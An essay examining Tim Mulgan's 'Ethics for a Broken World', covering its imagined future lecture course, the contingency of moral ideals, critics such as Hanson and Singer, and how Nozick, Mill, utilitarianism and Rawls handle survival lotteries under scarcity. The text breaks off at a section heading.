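# Tim Mulgan's Broken World: Judging the Ethics of an Affluent Age from a Ruined Future

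## The book and its thought experiment

*Ethics for a Broken World* (2011) is a book of moral and political philosophy by Tim Mulgan, then at the University of St Andrews and later at Auckland. Nearly all of it is the transcript of an imaginary university course. The lecturer lives some generations from now, after climate change has left too few resources to keep everyone alive, and teaches the philosophy of our own time. The students read Robert Nozick and John Rawls roughly as students now read the Greeks, and ask how much of it is useful to people who can't take survival for granted.

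Mulgan is a utilitarian, and had already written books on how much utilitarianism demands of people and on obligations to future generations. In *Utilitarianism for a broken future* (2010), a report to the Club of Amsterdam that previews the book, he explains that utilitarians judge everything, from single acts to whole legal systems, by its effect on well-being, and count everyone's well-being equally, wherever and whenever they live. He also says there that only an impartial morality of this kind can help people think clearly about dangerous climate change. He is more guarded in the book. Stephen Nathanson, in a review of *Ethics for a Broken World*, found that utilitarianism looks more promising there than its rivals, but that neither Mulgan nor the lecturer endorses it.

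Mulgan speaks in his own voice only in a three-page preface. The *Introductory lecture* (2011) follows, in which a lecturer welcomes students to "Ancient Philosophy III: American and European philosophy in the age of affluence". The "affluent age" is the lecturer's name for our time, a period of two or three centuries that ended when humans broke the world's climate. Nathanson guesses that the course takes place fifty or a hundred years from now. The lecturer's remarks suggest a somewhat later date, since the affluent age ended "a handful of generations ago" and dark times followed it.

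Seventeen further lectures fall into four parts. The first part, on rights, has four lectures on Nozick, the American libertarian who wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and one on nationalism. Six lectures on utilitarianism come next, then four on the social contract (Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and above all Rawls) and two on democracy. Usually the lecturer explains a theory, looks for its weak points, and then asks whether it still works in the broken world. Two imaginary time-travellers help with this, one who goes back to the affluent age and one who comes forward from it.

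The fictional voice also lets Mulgan write in ways that academic prose rarely allows. A "historical note" explains to the students what guns were and expresses amazement that affluent democracies let private citizens own them. In a review for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, which the economist Robin Hanson excerpts in the blog post *Ethics For A Broken World*, Peter Singer picked out the lecturer's account of a favourite affluent pastime, driving inefficient carbon-fuelled vehicles around in circles. The people of the broken world are also angry, which Mulgan defends in the preface by asking, "if you broke somebody's world, how much sympathy would you expect?"

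### What makes a world broken

The definition starts from a phrase in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), *favourable conditions*, which a society enjoys when it can meet all basic needs without sacrificing any basic liberties. Rawls assumed such conditions, and Mulgan thinks modern Western political philosophy has followed him, so its disputes are about how to distribute whatever lies above that minimum. In a later short book, *Utilitarianism* (2020), Mulgan lists three further assumptions that let philosophers neglect the future: that future people will be better off than present people, that their world will resemble ours in most ways that matter morally, and that their interests will mostly coincide with ours. Rawls gave justice between generations ten pages. Anyone who believes all this has little reason to write about the subject at length, because good institutions and a growing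 economy serve both present and future people.

A *broken world* lacks favourable conditions. Its natural resources can't meet the basic needs of its population. Breathable air, drinkable water, arable land and fuel are all scarce, and the weather is so unpredictable that nobody can count on a harvest. Some regions are worse than others, and some are uninhabitable. Each generation is worse off than the last, and the affluent way of life is gone for good. (The steady decline sits a little awkwardly with the lecturer's remark that civilisation is "still emerging" from the dark times. The shortage does most of the philosophical work.)

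A broken world therefore differs from one that is merely poorer. Suppose a settlement of a hundred people has enough water for a hundred and twenty. The water may go to the wrong people, but some division of it would keep everyone alive. If the supply falls to enough for eighty, no division can do that, and if nobody can live on four fifths of a ration, an equal division kills all hundred. In the Club of Amsterdam report, Mulgan uses a similar case, without the numbers, to argue that when an equal share is too small to live on, it makes more sense to give people an equal chance of an adequate share. This reasoning leads to the book's most notorious institution, the survival lottery, a social procedure that decides by chance who lives and who dies.

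Mulgan doesn't always hold to the strict definition. In the same report he remarks that any future in which people are worse off will *seem* broken to us, long before anyone starves, because people come to think they need what they have. That is plausible as psychology, but a society that has lost air travel and expensive medicine can still guarantee everyone food and water, so it wouldn't need the lottery.

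The definition also excludes present-day poverty. "This is not our world", Mulgan writes, because humanity now has the resources to meet everyone's needs. People go hungry today even though enough food exists to feed them. This contrast holds for the world as a whole but is less clear for particular communities. The lecturer's own precedent for the survival lottery is the Inuit, whose communities, he says, had to decide at the start of each winter who would still be alive the next summer. Mozaffar Qizilbash (2019) also objects that the book briefly presents the economist Amartya Sen as an "affluent thinker", since some of Sen's work is about extreme deprivation and survival. Qizilbash is right about the label, because "affluent" describes a set of background assumptions that not every philosopher of the affluent age shared.

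Extinction is a separate case from a broken world, which still has people whose lives go well or badly and who have claims on one another. Mulgan calls a future without any such beings "empty". In *Philosophy for an ending world* (2024), he presents a separate thought experiment about approaching extinction, in which humanity knows that the world will end in two hundred years and that nothing can prevent it. He also discusses broken futures and then imminent extinction in his article *From Brad to worse* (2022).

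### Why a possible future is enough

Mulgan calls the broken world a *credible future*, meaning a possible future that no one can reasonably be confident will not happen. It involves nothing scientifically impossible and assumes nothing implausible about how humans behave. He needs to claim only that what people have done and are still doing *might* one day leave the world broken, or close to it. He doesn't predict that this will happen, and he deliberately doesn't estimate how likely it is. He wrote in the NZ Herald that people easily dispute claims about probabilities, and gave the controversy over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his example.

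The future Mulgan describes needs to be credible, even though philosophers often test theories on cases that could never occur. Rawls's best-known device, for example, has people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they are. But a defender of a theory can dismiss a bizarre case by saying that the theory wasn't designed for such circumstances and will never be needed in them. That reply doesn't work for circumstances in which the defender's own descendants may have to live. Credibility also helps with motivation, because it is hard to feel answerable to people who could never exist, and Mulgan's proposal in the NZ Herald is to imagine the inhabitants of a credible future and ask how we could justify ourselves to them.

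Many futures meet this low standard, though. Mulgan also counts as credible a "post-scarcity" future, with more than enough resources to satisfy everyone's desires, and virtual, digital and extraterrestrial futures, which he says could turn out broken as well. In *Utilitarianism*, he advises attending to futures that are unsettling and worrying as well as credible, because these challenge the presuppositions of current ethics. That is a reasonable way to choose cases for testing a theory, but deciding how much to give up now to avoid one credible future rather than another also requires some judgment of how likely they are.

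### Ideals and their circumstances

Mulgan says in the preface that the book "is not primarily about climate change". One of his main aims is to show that our moral and political ideals are contingent, meaning that they depend on the circumstances in which people came to hold them.

The argument for this starts from how philosophers commonly test a principle, which is by checking it against their judgements about particular cases. At the start of the lecture on *Act utilitarianism*, the lecturer complains that Nozick's method relied on intuitions tied to an optimistic world, where productivity outweighed scarcity and each generation did better than the last. Had Nozick grown up amid shortage, he might have had different intuitions. So a principle's fit with his intuitions is evidence about how to live in conditions like his, but much weaker evidence about how to live in others. Mulgan's usual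 example is rights. We think of a right as something that society must guarantee to everyone. A society that can't keep everyone alive can't think of a right to subsistence in that way, and would have to drop the right or reconceive it, perhaps as an equal chance. Singer noticed the same shift in judgements about duties to the needy. Affluent readers found utilitarianism's extreme demands on people's generosity absurd, but the students do not.

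Nathanson rightly argues that this isn't relativism, though it can sound like it. The standard relativist ties morality to people's beliefs and attitudes, so that a survival lottery would be right in the broken world because people there approve of it. Mulgan instead ties moral principles to people's circumstances, much as a doctor gives a child a smaller dose than an adult. How much food there is doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a whole society can be mistaken about which rules suit it, and the lecturer plainly thinks the affluent age was.

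The contingency thesis is a bigger problem for some philosophers than for others. Rawls stated his assumption, so a Rawlsian can accept that the theory covers only societies with favourable conditions and look for a replacement elsewhere. Someone who believes in natural rights that hold for all people at all times can't limit the theory in this way. Utilitarians always expected the rules to change with the facts while the underlying standard stayed the same, so they may feel vindicated, though Mulgan, who devised the test, is a utilitarian himself. But in *Utilitarianism for a Broken World* (2015), he argues that the broken world affects moral theory itself as well as its applications, and that the rule utilitarianism that survives (the kind that looks for the best moral code rather than the best single act) is less moderate and less liberal than its defenders might hope.

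To cast doubt on a supposedly universal principle, Mulgan only needs the students' intuitions to differ from Nozick's because of how much people have to eat. He can therefore grant the objection that if comfort distorts moral judgement, hunger presumably does too, which would make the students' intuitions no better than Nozick's.

### The reviews

Mulgan's other stated purpose is to get readers to think about their relations to future people, and the fiction does more to achieve this than the arguments. Nathanson called the book extraordinary. He noted that it contains little direct discussion of what anyone owes to future people, but thought its main impact might still be on that subject, because readers come away caring about the lecturer's world and regretting their part in it. Alfred Archer, in *Ethics For A Broken World by Tim Mulgan* (2012), also found the anger effective, and praised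 the book as accessible, entertaining and even funny. A notice in *Political Studies Review* (2013) described abundance as the "foundational assumption" of affluent philosophy, and the book as an experiment in assuming it is false. Laura Valentini reviewed the book for *Mind* (2013). In 2016 the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy supported a three-day conference, *Ethics for a Broken World*, with papers on topics ranging from reproductive morality to apocalypse in Swahili novels.

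The reviewers disagree about whom the book suits. Archer thinks its central goal is to reintroduce the main ideas of contemporary political thought, and he doubts that it would work for a newcomer. He writes that it would be "a strange book to give to someone" with no knowledge of the theories, though he calls this a minor point. Nathanson thinks the expositions are clear enough for students and interested non-professionals. Both can be right, because even if the explanations are clear, much of the book's effect comes from seeing a familiar doctrine look odd, which only works for readers who already know the doctrine.

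### Hanson's objection

The most hostile response came from Hanson, who relied on Singer's review. He accepts the premise, since he also expects a future without affluence, but he found the book "pretty laughable" as futurism. As he understood it, Mulgan's future people think about morality mainly as a matter of what their ancestors should have done for them. History is full of poor cultures, he argued, but their moral and political thought has hardly ever taken that form. It has mostly dealt with how living people who interact often should treat one another, as one would expect if morality has a practical function.

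Past wars consumed resources that could have built roads, canals and irrigation, and most past societies neglected innovation. Nearly everyone alive would be richer if their ancestors had behaved better, but almost no one holds it against them. Hanson says people talk about their ancestors to celebrate victories that make their own group look good, or to feel superior to the backwardness of the past. He adds that even Christians, who believe their first ancestors disobeyed God, save their harsh words for Satan. He expects people in a poorer future to drift back towards the morality of traditional farmers. He concludes that the book, like most talk about the future, is really an argument about whom to blame today.

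Part of this does not apply to the book. Three of the lectures apply Nozick, utilitarianism and Rawls to how the inhabitants of the broken world should treat each other, and Archer reports that they pass judgement on us only "occasionally". The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks. A fourteenth-century king who ruined a province had little idea how that would affect the twentieth century, whereas the students know that people of the affluent age had the evidence about climate change and carried on.

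The main reply, however, is that Mulgan is asking whether we could justify our conduct to future people. Archer says explicitly that the aim is not to investigate how they will actually think. People can have a good complaint that they never make. A child whose guardian squandered her inheritance has been wronged even if she grows up grateful. Hanson's evidence about how often descendants complain therefore has no bearing on whether they would be right to complain.

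That reply works for the claim about justification, but Mulgan can't use it everywhere, because he often writes as though the actual reactions of future people matter. In the NZ Herald he asks how they "will" think of rights, and says that urgency comes from asking how actual people would think about us. In *Answering to future people* (2016), he asks whether we should be guided by the judgements of a broken future's inhabitants or by our own, which is a real choice only if their judgements are more than our own moral conclusions attributed to them. If he means the reactions people would really have, then Hanson's evidence counts, and the inhabitants of a broken world might well be too busy with each other to think about us. If he means the reactions that would be warranted, then somebody must first use ordinary moral argument to work out which those are. Imagining the angry students can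 make the conclusion vivid, but it can't add to the case for it.

So the objection does some damage to the aim of making future people vivid, since part of that vividness comes from imagining that they will accuse us, and they may never do so. It does very little damage to the contingency thesis. Hanson's own forecast, that poorer descendants will return to something like the morals of farmers, is also a contingency thesis. It is less comfortable than Mulgan's because it raises the possibility that people in a broken world would have no interest in fair lotteries and would simply look after their own. Mulgan would hardly deny the charge that the book is really about the present. The publisher describes the aim of *Ethics for a Broken World* as looking at "our present with the benefit of hindsight".

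## Rights, liberty and utility when not everyone can survive

### Nozick and the people who come later

Scarcity seems at first to pose little problem for Nozick's theory, because the rights he defended never guaranteed anyone food. In the first lecture of *Ethics for a Broken World*, the lecturer describes these rights as natural, absolute and almost entirely negative. A negative right only forbids interference. If a disabled person has a negative right to climb a wall, other people must let her try, but they don't have to help her. Nozick allowed claims to help only when someone had promised it, or when it was needed to enforce a right or correct a past injustice. Need alone creates no claim, so a person could starve in his free society without anyone violating her rights. A government with too little food for its people can still forbid assault and theft, and in that sense it can still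 uphold the rights Nozick listed.

Nozick's account of property relies on the assumption of plenty. He starts from self-ownership, the idea that each person owns her body, labour and talents much as she might own an apple. She also owns whatever she makes from things she already owns. But nobody makes things from nothing, so at some point somebody had to take land or water that belonged to no one. For Nozick, people own something justly if it was first acquired justly and then changed hands only through just transfers, such as sales and gifts. To limit first acquisitions, he adapted Locke's condition that people may take only if they leave "enough and as good" for others, known as the *Lockean proviso*. In Nozick's weaker version, nobody may end up worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. He thought a market economy would nearly always meet this condition, since private property makes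 a society much more productive.

In *The Lockean proviso* (2011), the lecturer notices that ownership now depends on the future as well as the past, because later events determine whether an acquisition leaves others worse off. That opens the way for an argument against Nozick on his own terms:

1. Nobody justly owns a thing unless its original acquisition was just.
2. An acquisition is just only if it leaves no one worse off than they would have been without property.
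3. "No one" includes people who are born later.
4. The unconstrained use of property caused dangerous climate change, and left some inhabitants of the broken world worse off than they would have been without property.
5. So the acquisitions that led to the broken world were unjust, and nobody justly owned what came from them.

In *Nozick in a broken world* (2011), the lecturer supports the factual premise by pointing out that some people in the broken world want to stop trying to rebuild industry and return to primitive ways of life. They would rather have lived in the Stone Age, in an undamaged world, than live as they do now. Nozick objected to paternalism, so he could hardly tell them that they are mistaken about their own good. Singer raised the related difficulty that the first person to fence a field can't know whether private property will help or harm people centuries later. Her ignorance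 may excuse her, but it doesn't give her ownership of the field. A chapter on libertarian climate ethics from E-International Relations compares people who grew rich on early emissions with someone who innocently buys a stolen painting and must still return it.

The same argument applies to Nozick's best-known example. Nozick starts with whatever distribution of wealth you think is fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who finishes the season $250,000 richer. The new distribution is unequal, but everyone chose to pay, and Nozick adds that third parties still have the shares they had before. Nathanson asks whether a system of voluntary transfers is just if it ends in a broken world. If the fans drive to the games and the fuel they burn helps to ruin harvests two centuries later, the farmers of that time are third parties who agreed to nothing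 and whose shares have changed. This shows that the consent of buyer and seller isn't enough to make the outcome just. It doesn't show that the 25-cent payments were wrong, since a government could restrict the fuel and leave Chamberlain his money.

Libertarians have several replies. One is that growth compensates for the damage, so later people are richer than they would have been without property, even in a hotter world. That might be true of a warm and prosperous future, but it is much harder to believe of a world that can't feed its people. A stubborn Nozickian could still point out that Stone Age people often starved too.

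The best reply is that the trouble came from too little property rather than too much. Nobody owned the atmosphere, so nobody could charge for its use or keep polluters out. Nozick thought that private owners protect future people by holding resources back to sell later. Emissions that destroy a farmer's land also violate her rights, just as a factory does when it poisons her well. *Justice and Climate Change* (2009), an article in *The Independent Review*, argued that if man-made climate change is an injustice, libertarians should be eager to propose ways of protecting its victims. The lecturer anticipates a version of this reply, in which Nozick denies that a truly free society could break its world. He answers that this only widens the gap between Nozick's fantasy and affluent reality. That answer is too quick, because the reply concedes that affluent people had no right to emit as they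 did, which is most of what the students want from Nozick. The main problem with the reply is that his minimal state would need the power to limit everybody's emissions.

The weakest step in the argument against Nozick is the premise that future people count. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, explain that libertarians have traditionally understood rights as protecting choices, so only beings who can already choose have rights now. If rights protected interests instead, future people could have them, but it might then be permissible to force an adult to give up smoking for her own good, which few libertarians could accept. So the hostility to paternalism that the lecturer uses against Nozick is also a libertarian's reason for denying rights to future people. That denial is hard to accept in a case Steiner and Vallentyne describe, where someone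 sets a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow. She has no rights when he sets it, but she has them when it goes off. It seems at least arguable that he wrongs her, though Steiner and Vallentyne leave the matter open.

If future people do have rights, Steiner and Vallentyne favour a much stricter proviso than Nozick's. Under it, each person may use up only an equal share of the value of natural resources unless she compensates the others. With ten people in one generation and twenty in the next, each may use a thirtieth, so the first ten may use only a third between them. The affluent age would violate this proviso long before anyone starved.

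Even Nozick's own proviso would restrict owners severely once the world had broken. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he says that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, unless his own precautions saved it. In a broken world many owners would be in that position. (According to Arvan (2014), in *Justice as Fairness in a Broken World*, Mulgan even derives a survival lottery from Nozick's premises, as he does from the other main theories in the course.)

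### Mill and the climate sceptics

John Stuart Mill defended liberty by its benefits rather than by natural rights, so his argument is more vulnerable if liberty has bad results. *Mill on liberty* (2011) introduces his principle that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill also applied this principle to speech, and assumed that people who can speak freely will tend to move towards true and useful opinions.

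The lecturer thinks the affluent age refuted Mill's optimism that the better argument will win. Nathanson reports that he can't understand why affluent societies let people keep spreading dangerous falsehoods about the climate after the evidence had become incontrovertible. Mill's optimism depends on having time, since a rich society can tolerate being wrong for thirty years while the better argument slowly wins, but only if it can later undo the mistake.

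The lecturer also gives the best defence of Mill, that under censorship the sceptics might have silenced the evidence instead. The censors would have worked for the same governments that failed to act on climate change, so there is little reason to think they would have picked the right side. Mill made the general point himself, in a passage that C. L. Ten quotes in an essay on The Victorian Web. He says we can never be sure that an opinion we suppress is false, "and if we were sure, stifling it would be an evil still". The second claim doesn't depend on truth winning, because Mill thought that people who never hear their beliefs challenged stop understanding them. The legal scholar Vincent Blasi has since raised a question similar to the lecturer's, though without assuming a catastrophe. He asks whether Mill's reasons still hold now that the conditions for inquiry and persuasion have changed.

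Mill said that people may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. A column denying climate change looks more like the printed opinion, because any harm comes later and through many other people's decisions. But the column might contribute to far more deaths than the mob could cause, so Mill's distinction works badly for slow disasters, even though it works well for riots.

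Mill's harm principle could survive in the broken world while protecting very little liberty. Mulgan points out in his Club of Amsterdam report that any inefficiency in growing food there, or any work diverted from necessities to luxuries, leads to starvation. Planting roses where potatoes would grow therefore harms others. A government could follow Mill's principle strictly and still control what people grow, eat and do for a living.

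### Votes that bind the unborn

The course ends with a challenge to democracy. In Singer's summary, governments make decisions that affect future generations, so no democracy has the consent of the governed, or even of a majority of them. If a hundred citizens vote 60 to 40 for a policy that will also affect three hundred people not yet born, the sixty who voted for it are only 15 per cent of the people affected.

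The complaint that unborn people never consented applies to every possible decision that shapes their lives, so it can't show which decisions were wrong. No king or dictator has their consent, and neither does a parliament that votes to ban coal, since the ban also affects them.

The charge is stronger when it concerns interests. Bentham argued that democracy promotes well-being because it gives people control over decisions that affect them. Future people have none, so his argument gives no reason to expect democracy to serve them, and some reason to fear that voters will treat them as a despot treats his subjects. Nathanson finds it hard not to see democracies as seriously defective, because they knew about climate change and still failed to prevent the broken world.

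But a defective system can still be better than the alternatives. According to the chapter from E-International Relations, the former Soviet states are responsible for a large portion of accumulated greenhouse gases, even though they remain much poorer than the West. One-party rule didn't protect the future there. The lecturer's evidence therefore better supports giving future people some representation than giving up elections.

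In *Democracy* (2011), the lecturer also asks whether majority rule suits the broken world itself. If a hundred people have food for eighty, eighty of them can vote to keep all of it. People who lose a vote in a rich country usually lose money or influence, but here they would lose their lives, so any acceptable democracy would have to prevent an ordinary majority from deciding how food is distributed.

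### Acts, rules and the sheriff

The simplest version of utilitarianism is *act utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Mulgan defines it this way in *Acts, rules and institutions*, a chapter of his textbook *Understanding Utilitarianism*. Philosophers usually object that this view is far too demanding. In the Club of Amsterdam report, Mulgan imagines that you have ten dollars and could either see a film or pay a charity to restore someone's sight. You give the money away and withdraw another ten dollars, but then you face the same choice again, so you never see the film.

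In *Utilitarianism in a broken world*, three graduate students each play one kind of utilitarian in a debate. The student playing "Act" admits that act utilitarianism is extremely demanding, but says that it always was, and that it is "more plausible now". Scarcity does weaken the objection that the theory demands too much. That objection appeals to a comfortable life that morality supposedly shouldn't take away. When there isn't enough food for everyone, people can't all have that life whatever theory they accept, and any decent rule will require a terrible sacrifice from somebody. The objection still has some force, because a person can accept that someone has to go without and deny that she must volunteer whenever her death would do slightly more good than her survival.

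The other standard objection concerns injustice. A sheriff in an isolated town knows that Bob is innocent of a murder. Most of the townspeople think Bob is guilty, and they will riot and kill several others unless the sheriff hangs him. An act utilitarian sheriff must hang Bob. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that anyone who treats the execution of an innocent person as an open question shows a corrupt mind. Mulgan answers that people in a broken world have to think the unthinkable, so willingness to do so becomes a virtue. Singer reports that the students don't find hanging Bob counterintuitive. They already live with an institution that lets some innocent people die so that others can live.

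Their experience only partly supports the sheriff. A fair lottery is public, and everyone faces the same risk. The sheriff lies about Bob's guilt and picks him because the mob already hates him. Someone who values openness and equal risk could therefore accept the lottery and condemn the hanging.

Rule utilitarianism can explain that difference. Its defenders judge individual acts by the moral code a community should adopt. *Rule utilitarianism* (2011) quotes the philosopher Brad Hooker, who holds that an act is wrong if the best code forbids it. The best code, or *ideal code*, is the one that would produce the greatest expected well-being if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. In *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (2017), Mulgan turns this into a question about what to teach the next generation.

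In favourable conditions the ideal code is fairly moderate. Teachers can't get most people to give away everything they have, so a code that required it would fail. The code also forbids hanging innocent people, because nobody can feel secure if officials may sacrifice them whenever it seems useful. A post on the blog Crooked Timber, *Utilitarianism: it all went wrong with Sidgwick* (2026), calls utilitarianism "impossibly demanding" as a guide for individuals and offers a similar remedy, the older idea of a public philosophy. The third student in the debate takes that approach by applying utilitarianism to institutions.

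Scarcity changes some of these calculations. In Nathanson's account, the student who defends rule utilitarianism denies that it must support ordinary morality, since a different world needs different rules. No code can promise everyone security when some people must die. But survivors would still need to trust whoever runs the lottery, and officials who were allowed to secretly frame an unpopular man would soon lose that trust. So the ideal code could plausibly accept the lottery and still forbid the sheriff to hang Bob. But it couldn't preserve the broad freedom of affluent people to spend their money as they please.

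### A threshold that falls

Utilitarians also face a problem about how many people there should be. On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Derek Parfit compared a world A, where ten billion people have wonderful lives, with a world Z, where a vast population have lives barely worth living. If each life in A scores 100, A's total is one trillion. If each life in Z scores 1, the total view implies that Z is better once it has more than a trillion people. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

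Mulgan gives two responses in the Club of Amsterdam report. He thinks people are really rejecting an *obligation* to turn A into Z. Rule utilitarians don't believe that we must always produce the best outcome, so they can admit that Z is better and still refuse to create it. He also uses a *lexical threshold*, a level of well-being such that lives above it outweigh any number of lives barely worth living. Such a threshold is hard to place. If it is at 50, a life at 50 matters incomparably more than a life at 49, though the two may be almost indistinguishable. Mulgan denies that the threshold is a fact about value. In his view, people set it when they deliberate, and it marks what each of them may refuse to give up. It therefore also determines the limits of people's rights.

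If people draw the line, they can move it. Mulgan expects the inhabitants of a broken world to draw it lower, since they can't insist on long lives or expensive medicine that hardly anyone can have. At the extreme, the line falls below survival, and people can claim only the equal chance. He admits that the details are speculative, because they depend on debates that people in that world would have to hold themselves.

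Critics can fairly ask what use a right is if it shrinks when it becomes hard to uphold. The rule utilitarian can answer that individuals may not trade rights away case by case, and that the moral code changes only when conditions change permanently. Mulgan adds that old rules reflect knowledge about what makes lives go well, so reformers should be very confident before they replace them. That caution is less useful in a broken world, because the old rules worked under conditions that no longer exist.

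Lowering the threshold also creates a conflict between its two uses. As a limit on what people can claim, it should reasonably fall when there is less to go round. But if it is also used to rank whole futures, lowering it could make a ruined future look better than it is, merely because its inhabitants had learned to expect less. Mulgan therefore needs separate measures of how well people live and what they can claim.

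### Whether the test is fair

Mulgan is a utilitarian, so readers may reasonably suspect that he has chosen a test that utilitarianism passes. Utilitarian rules adapt easily to scarcity, but that doesn't prove that utilitarianism is true. A defender of absolute rights may say that rights matter most when killing someone would be useful, and that a theory fails the test if it gives up those rights when resources are scarce.

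Mulgan also criticises his own side. In *From Brad to worse*, he uses a thought experiment about approaching extinction to challenge rule-consequentialism (the wider family to which rule utilitarianism belongs) over its commitment to leaving people free to decide whether to have children. The case against Nozick doesn't rely on utilitarian premises, since it uses a proviso that Nozick accepted. The suspicion of bias is more damaging to the comparison between theories, because showing that utilitarianism adapts more easily than its rivals doesn't show that its adapted verdicts are right.

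Qizilbash, who objected to the label "affluent" for Amartya Sen, also argues that the survivors could use some of Sen's work. He adds that Sen influenced Parfit's work on future generations, and he partly defends Sen against critics who say he neglected the environment.

Survivors in the broken world could learn from Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981), which found that Bengal had more food in 1943, when famine killed huge numbers of people, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Many of the dead were labourers whose wages no longer bought enough rice. People can therefore starve while food is available and everyone respects property rights, which is also a problem for Nozick. The broken world does have too little food, but if a hundred people have food for eighty and forty die, the shortage explains only twenty of the deaths, and Sen's work helps to explain the rest.

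Sen also argued that famines don't occur in functioning democracies with a free press, because newspapers report hunger early and governments want to win elections. His argument gives survivors a reason to keep both of these institutions of the affluent age, which the lecturer distrusts. It doesn't answer the lecturer's complaint about future people, because people who haven't been born can't vote a government out.

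## The survival lottery and Rawls's social contract

Even a community that distributed its food perfectly would have to decide who goes without when there is too little for everyone. In Mulgan's broken world, the *survival lottery* makes that decision. Nathanson explains that it is meant to keep the population at a size the available resources can support. Suppose a hundred people have enough water for sixty, so an equal share is too little to live on. If they draw sixty names and give each winner a full ration, sixty people live, and everyone starts with a 60 per cent chance of surviving.

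These numbers are a reason to reject equal division, but they aren't a reason to choose survivors at random. Sixty people would also live if the water went to the sixty strongest, or to the chief's relatives. The argument for a lottery is that it treats everyone alike. This argument assumes nobody has a better claim to the water than anyone else, which Arvan disputes. Mulgan doesn't recommend a lottery today, when there is enough for everyone. He writes in the NZ Herald that it would be "a monstrous violation of rights".

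### Harris's lottery

A better-known survival lottery comes from the British philosopher John Harris, in *The Survival Lottery* (1975). Harris imagined that surgeons had perfected organ transplants. Two patients are dying because Y needs a heart, Z needs lungs, and the hospital has no spare organs. They propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever transplants could save two or more people and no organs are available, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and doctors would kill him and use his organs. Since one death prevents at least two, everyone's chance of reaching old age might go up. Harris wanted to challenge the view that killing is worse than letting die. Y and Z are as innocent as the donor, and they will die if the doctors do nothing. In *Organ transplants*, a letter to *The Independent*, Harris (1994) insisted that he had been making an argument about the nature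 of utilitarian theory, not a proposal.

Harris's donor has a working heart and would live if left alone. In the water example, nobody has a secure supply for the lottery to take away, and at least forty people will die whatever anyone does. Someone can therefore reject Harris's lottery and accept Mulgan's. Harris (1978) quotes an objection from the philosopher J. G. Hanink that Y and Z can't have the donor killed without intending his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without intending theirs. A community that gives its water to sixty people needn't intend the deaths of the other forty either, and would welcome rain that saved them. The contrast is less clear if officials kill the losers instead of withholding their rations, or if they first have to empty the granary of a farmer who could have lived on what she grew, much as the donor could have lived with his own heart.

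Singer, who much later reviewed Mulgan's book, thought that Harris's lottery failed on utilitarian grounds. In *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, Singer (1977) had little objection to killing one person to save four, but he worried that the scheme would make people careless. A glutton who can count on getting a stranger's heart has less reason to look after his own. His diet doesn't make him more likely to be picked, and if it ruins his organs he may escape the draw altogether. Harris had excluded people who bring their illnesses on themselves, but Singer replied that nobody could identify them all, and that the alternative was to regulate almost everything people eat and do.

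A similar problem affects Mulgan's lottery. Suppose a hundred people draw lots for eighty rations, and one farmer works through the night to grow one more. Her chance of survival rises from 80 to 81 per cent, but she does all the extra work. If everyone decides that such work isn't worth the small gain, there will be fewer rations to draw for next year. So more people could die than necessary under a lottery that ignores work entirely.

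### Nozick, utilitarianism, Hobbes and Locke

Mulgan argues that most of the theories in the course would allow some kind of lottery. Nozick's principles, as Nathanson notes, seem to allow any arrangement that people voluntarily agree to, and that would include a lottery. Utilitarians would support whichever lottery produced the most well-being. Hobbes thought that people submit to a sovereign to escape violent death, so he could prefer an orderly draw to a war over the last of the food. Locke held that people should preserve the rest of humanity when their own survival isn't at stake, so a Lockean could see a lottery as a fair way to divide a common stock that is too small for everyone.

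Consent alone would not give Nozick a workable survival lottery. A family with a full granary has no reason to enter, so only hungry people would join, and they would have little food to allocate. Nozick would also need his proviso, which limits what owners may do with the last supplies.

Hobbes has a different problem, because he held that anyone may resist a sovereign who threatens his life. Every loser would therefore be entitled to rebel. In a passage that Arvan quotes, the lecturer answers that fear of death isn't everyone's strongest motive, and that a sovereign could cultivate others, such as a sense of honour or a concern for future generations. Arvan replies that a lottery can fail even if most people accept it, if enough of the losers reject it. His main evidence is *The Hunger Games*, in which a lottery that sends children to fight to the death ends in revolution, but a novel can't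 establish much about real societies. States have persuaded millions of conscripts to risk their lives, often by appealing to honour, though conscripts usually have a decent chance of surviving. A loser who is certain to die has nothing to lose by fighting, and in the water example there would be forty of them, so Arvan's worry is reasonable.

### Rawls's original position, broken

Rawls's contract is a thought experiment about what people would agree to if nobody could shape the terms to favour themselves. In the *original position*, people choose principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As the New Statesman (2025) explains, they don't know their health, wealth, race, sex or age. They don't know their aims in life either, so they want *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever their aims are.

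Rawls thought people in this position would use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. If the poorest people have 10 and the richest 100 in one society, and the poorest have 20 and the richest 40 in another, someone using maximin would choose the second. This reasoning supports what Rawls called the general conception of justice, on which everyone gets equal primary goods unless an inequality benefits everyone, including the worst off. Under favourable conditions, the people choosing would also give basic liberties priority over economic gains.

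In the fifteenth lecture, *Rawls in a broken world* (2011), three graduate students try to adapt this theory. The lecturer has asked them to speculate about what Rawls might have said, so they aren't necessarily giving their own views, let alone Mulgan's.

To construct a "broken original position", Student A first changes the facts that people behind the veil know. They know that their world is broken and that in bad times the harvest can't feed even a minimal population. They still want primary goods, but no distribution can give everyone enough for a worthwhile life. So they know they must accept some survival lottery, and they want one that gives everyone some chance of surviving. Student A then applies maximin to the lottery tickets and concludes that each person should get the most valuable ticket that society can guarantee to everyone, unless unequal tickets would benefit everyone.

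The switch from outcomes to tickets matters because the worst outcome under any policy in a broken world is death, so ordinary maximin gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. If there is water for sixty people out of a hundred, an equal lottery gives each person a 60 per cent chance of survival. If fifty-nine people instead keep a guaranteed ration and the other forty-one draw for the last one, sixty still live, but the worst ticket carries a chance of about 2 per cent. Student A's principle therefore selects the equal lottery.

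### Safe and Risky tickets

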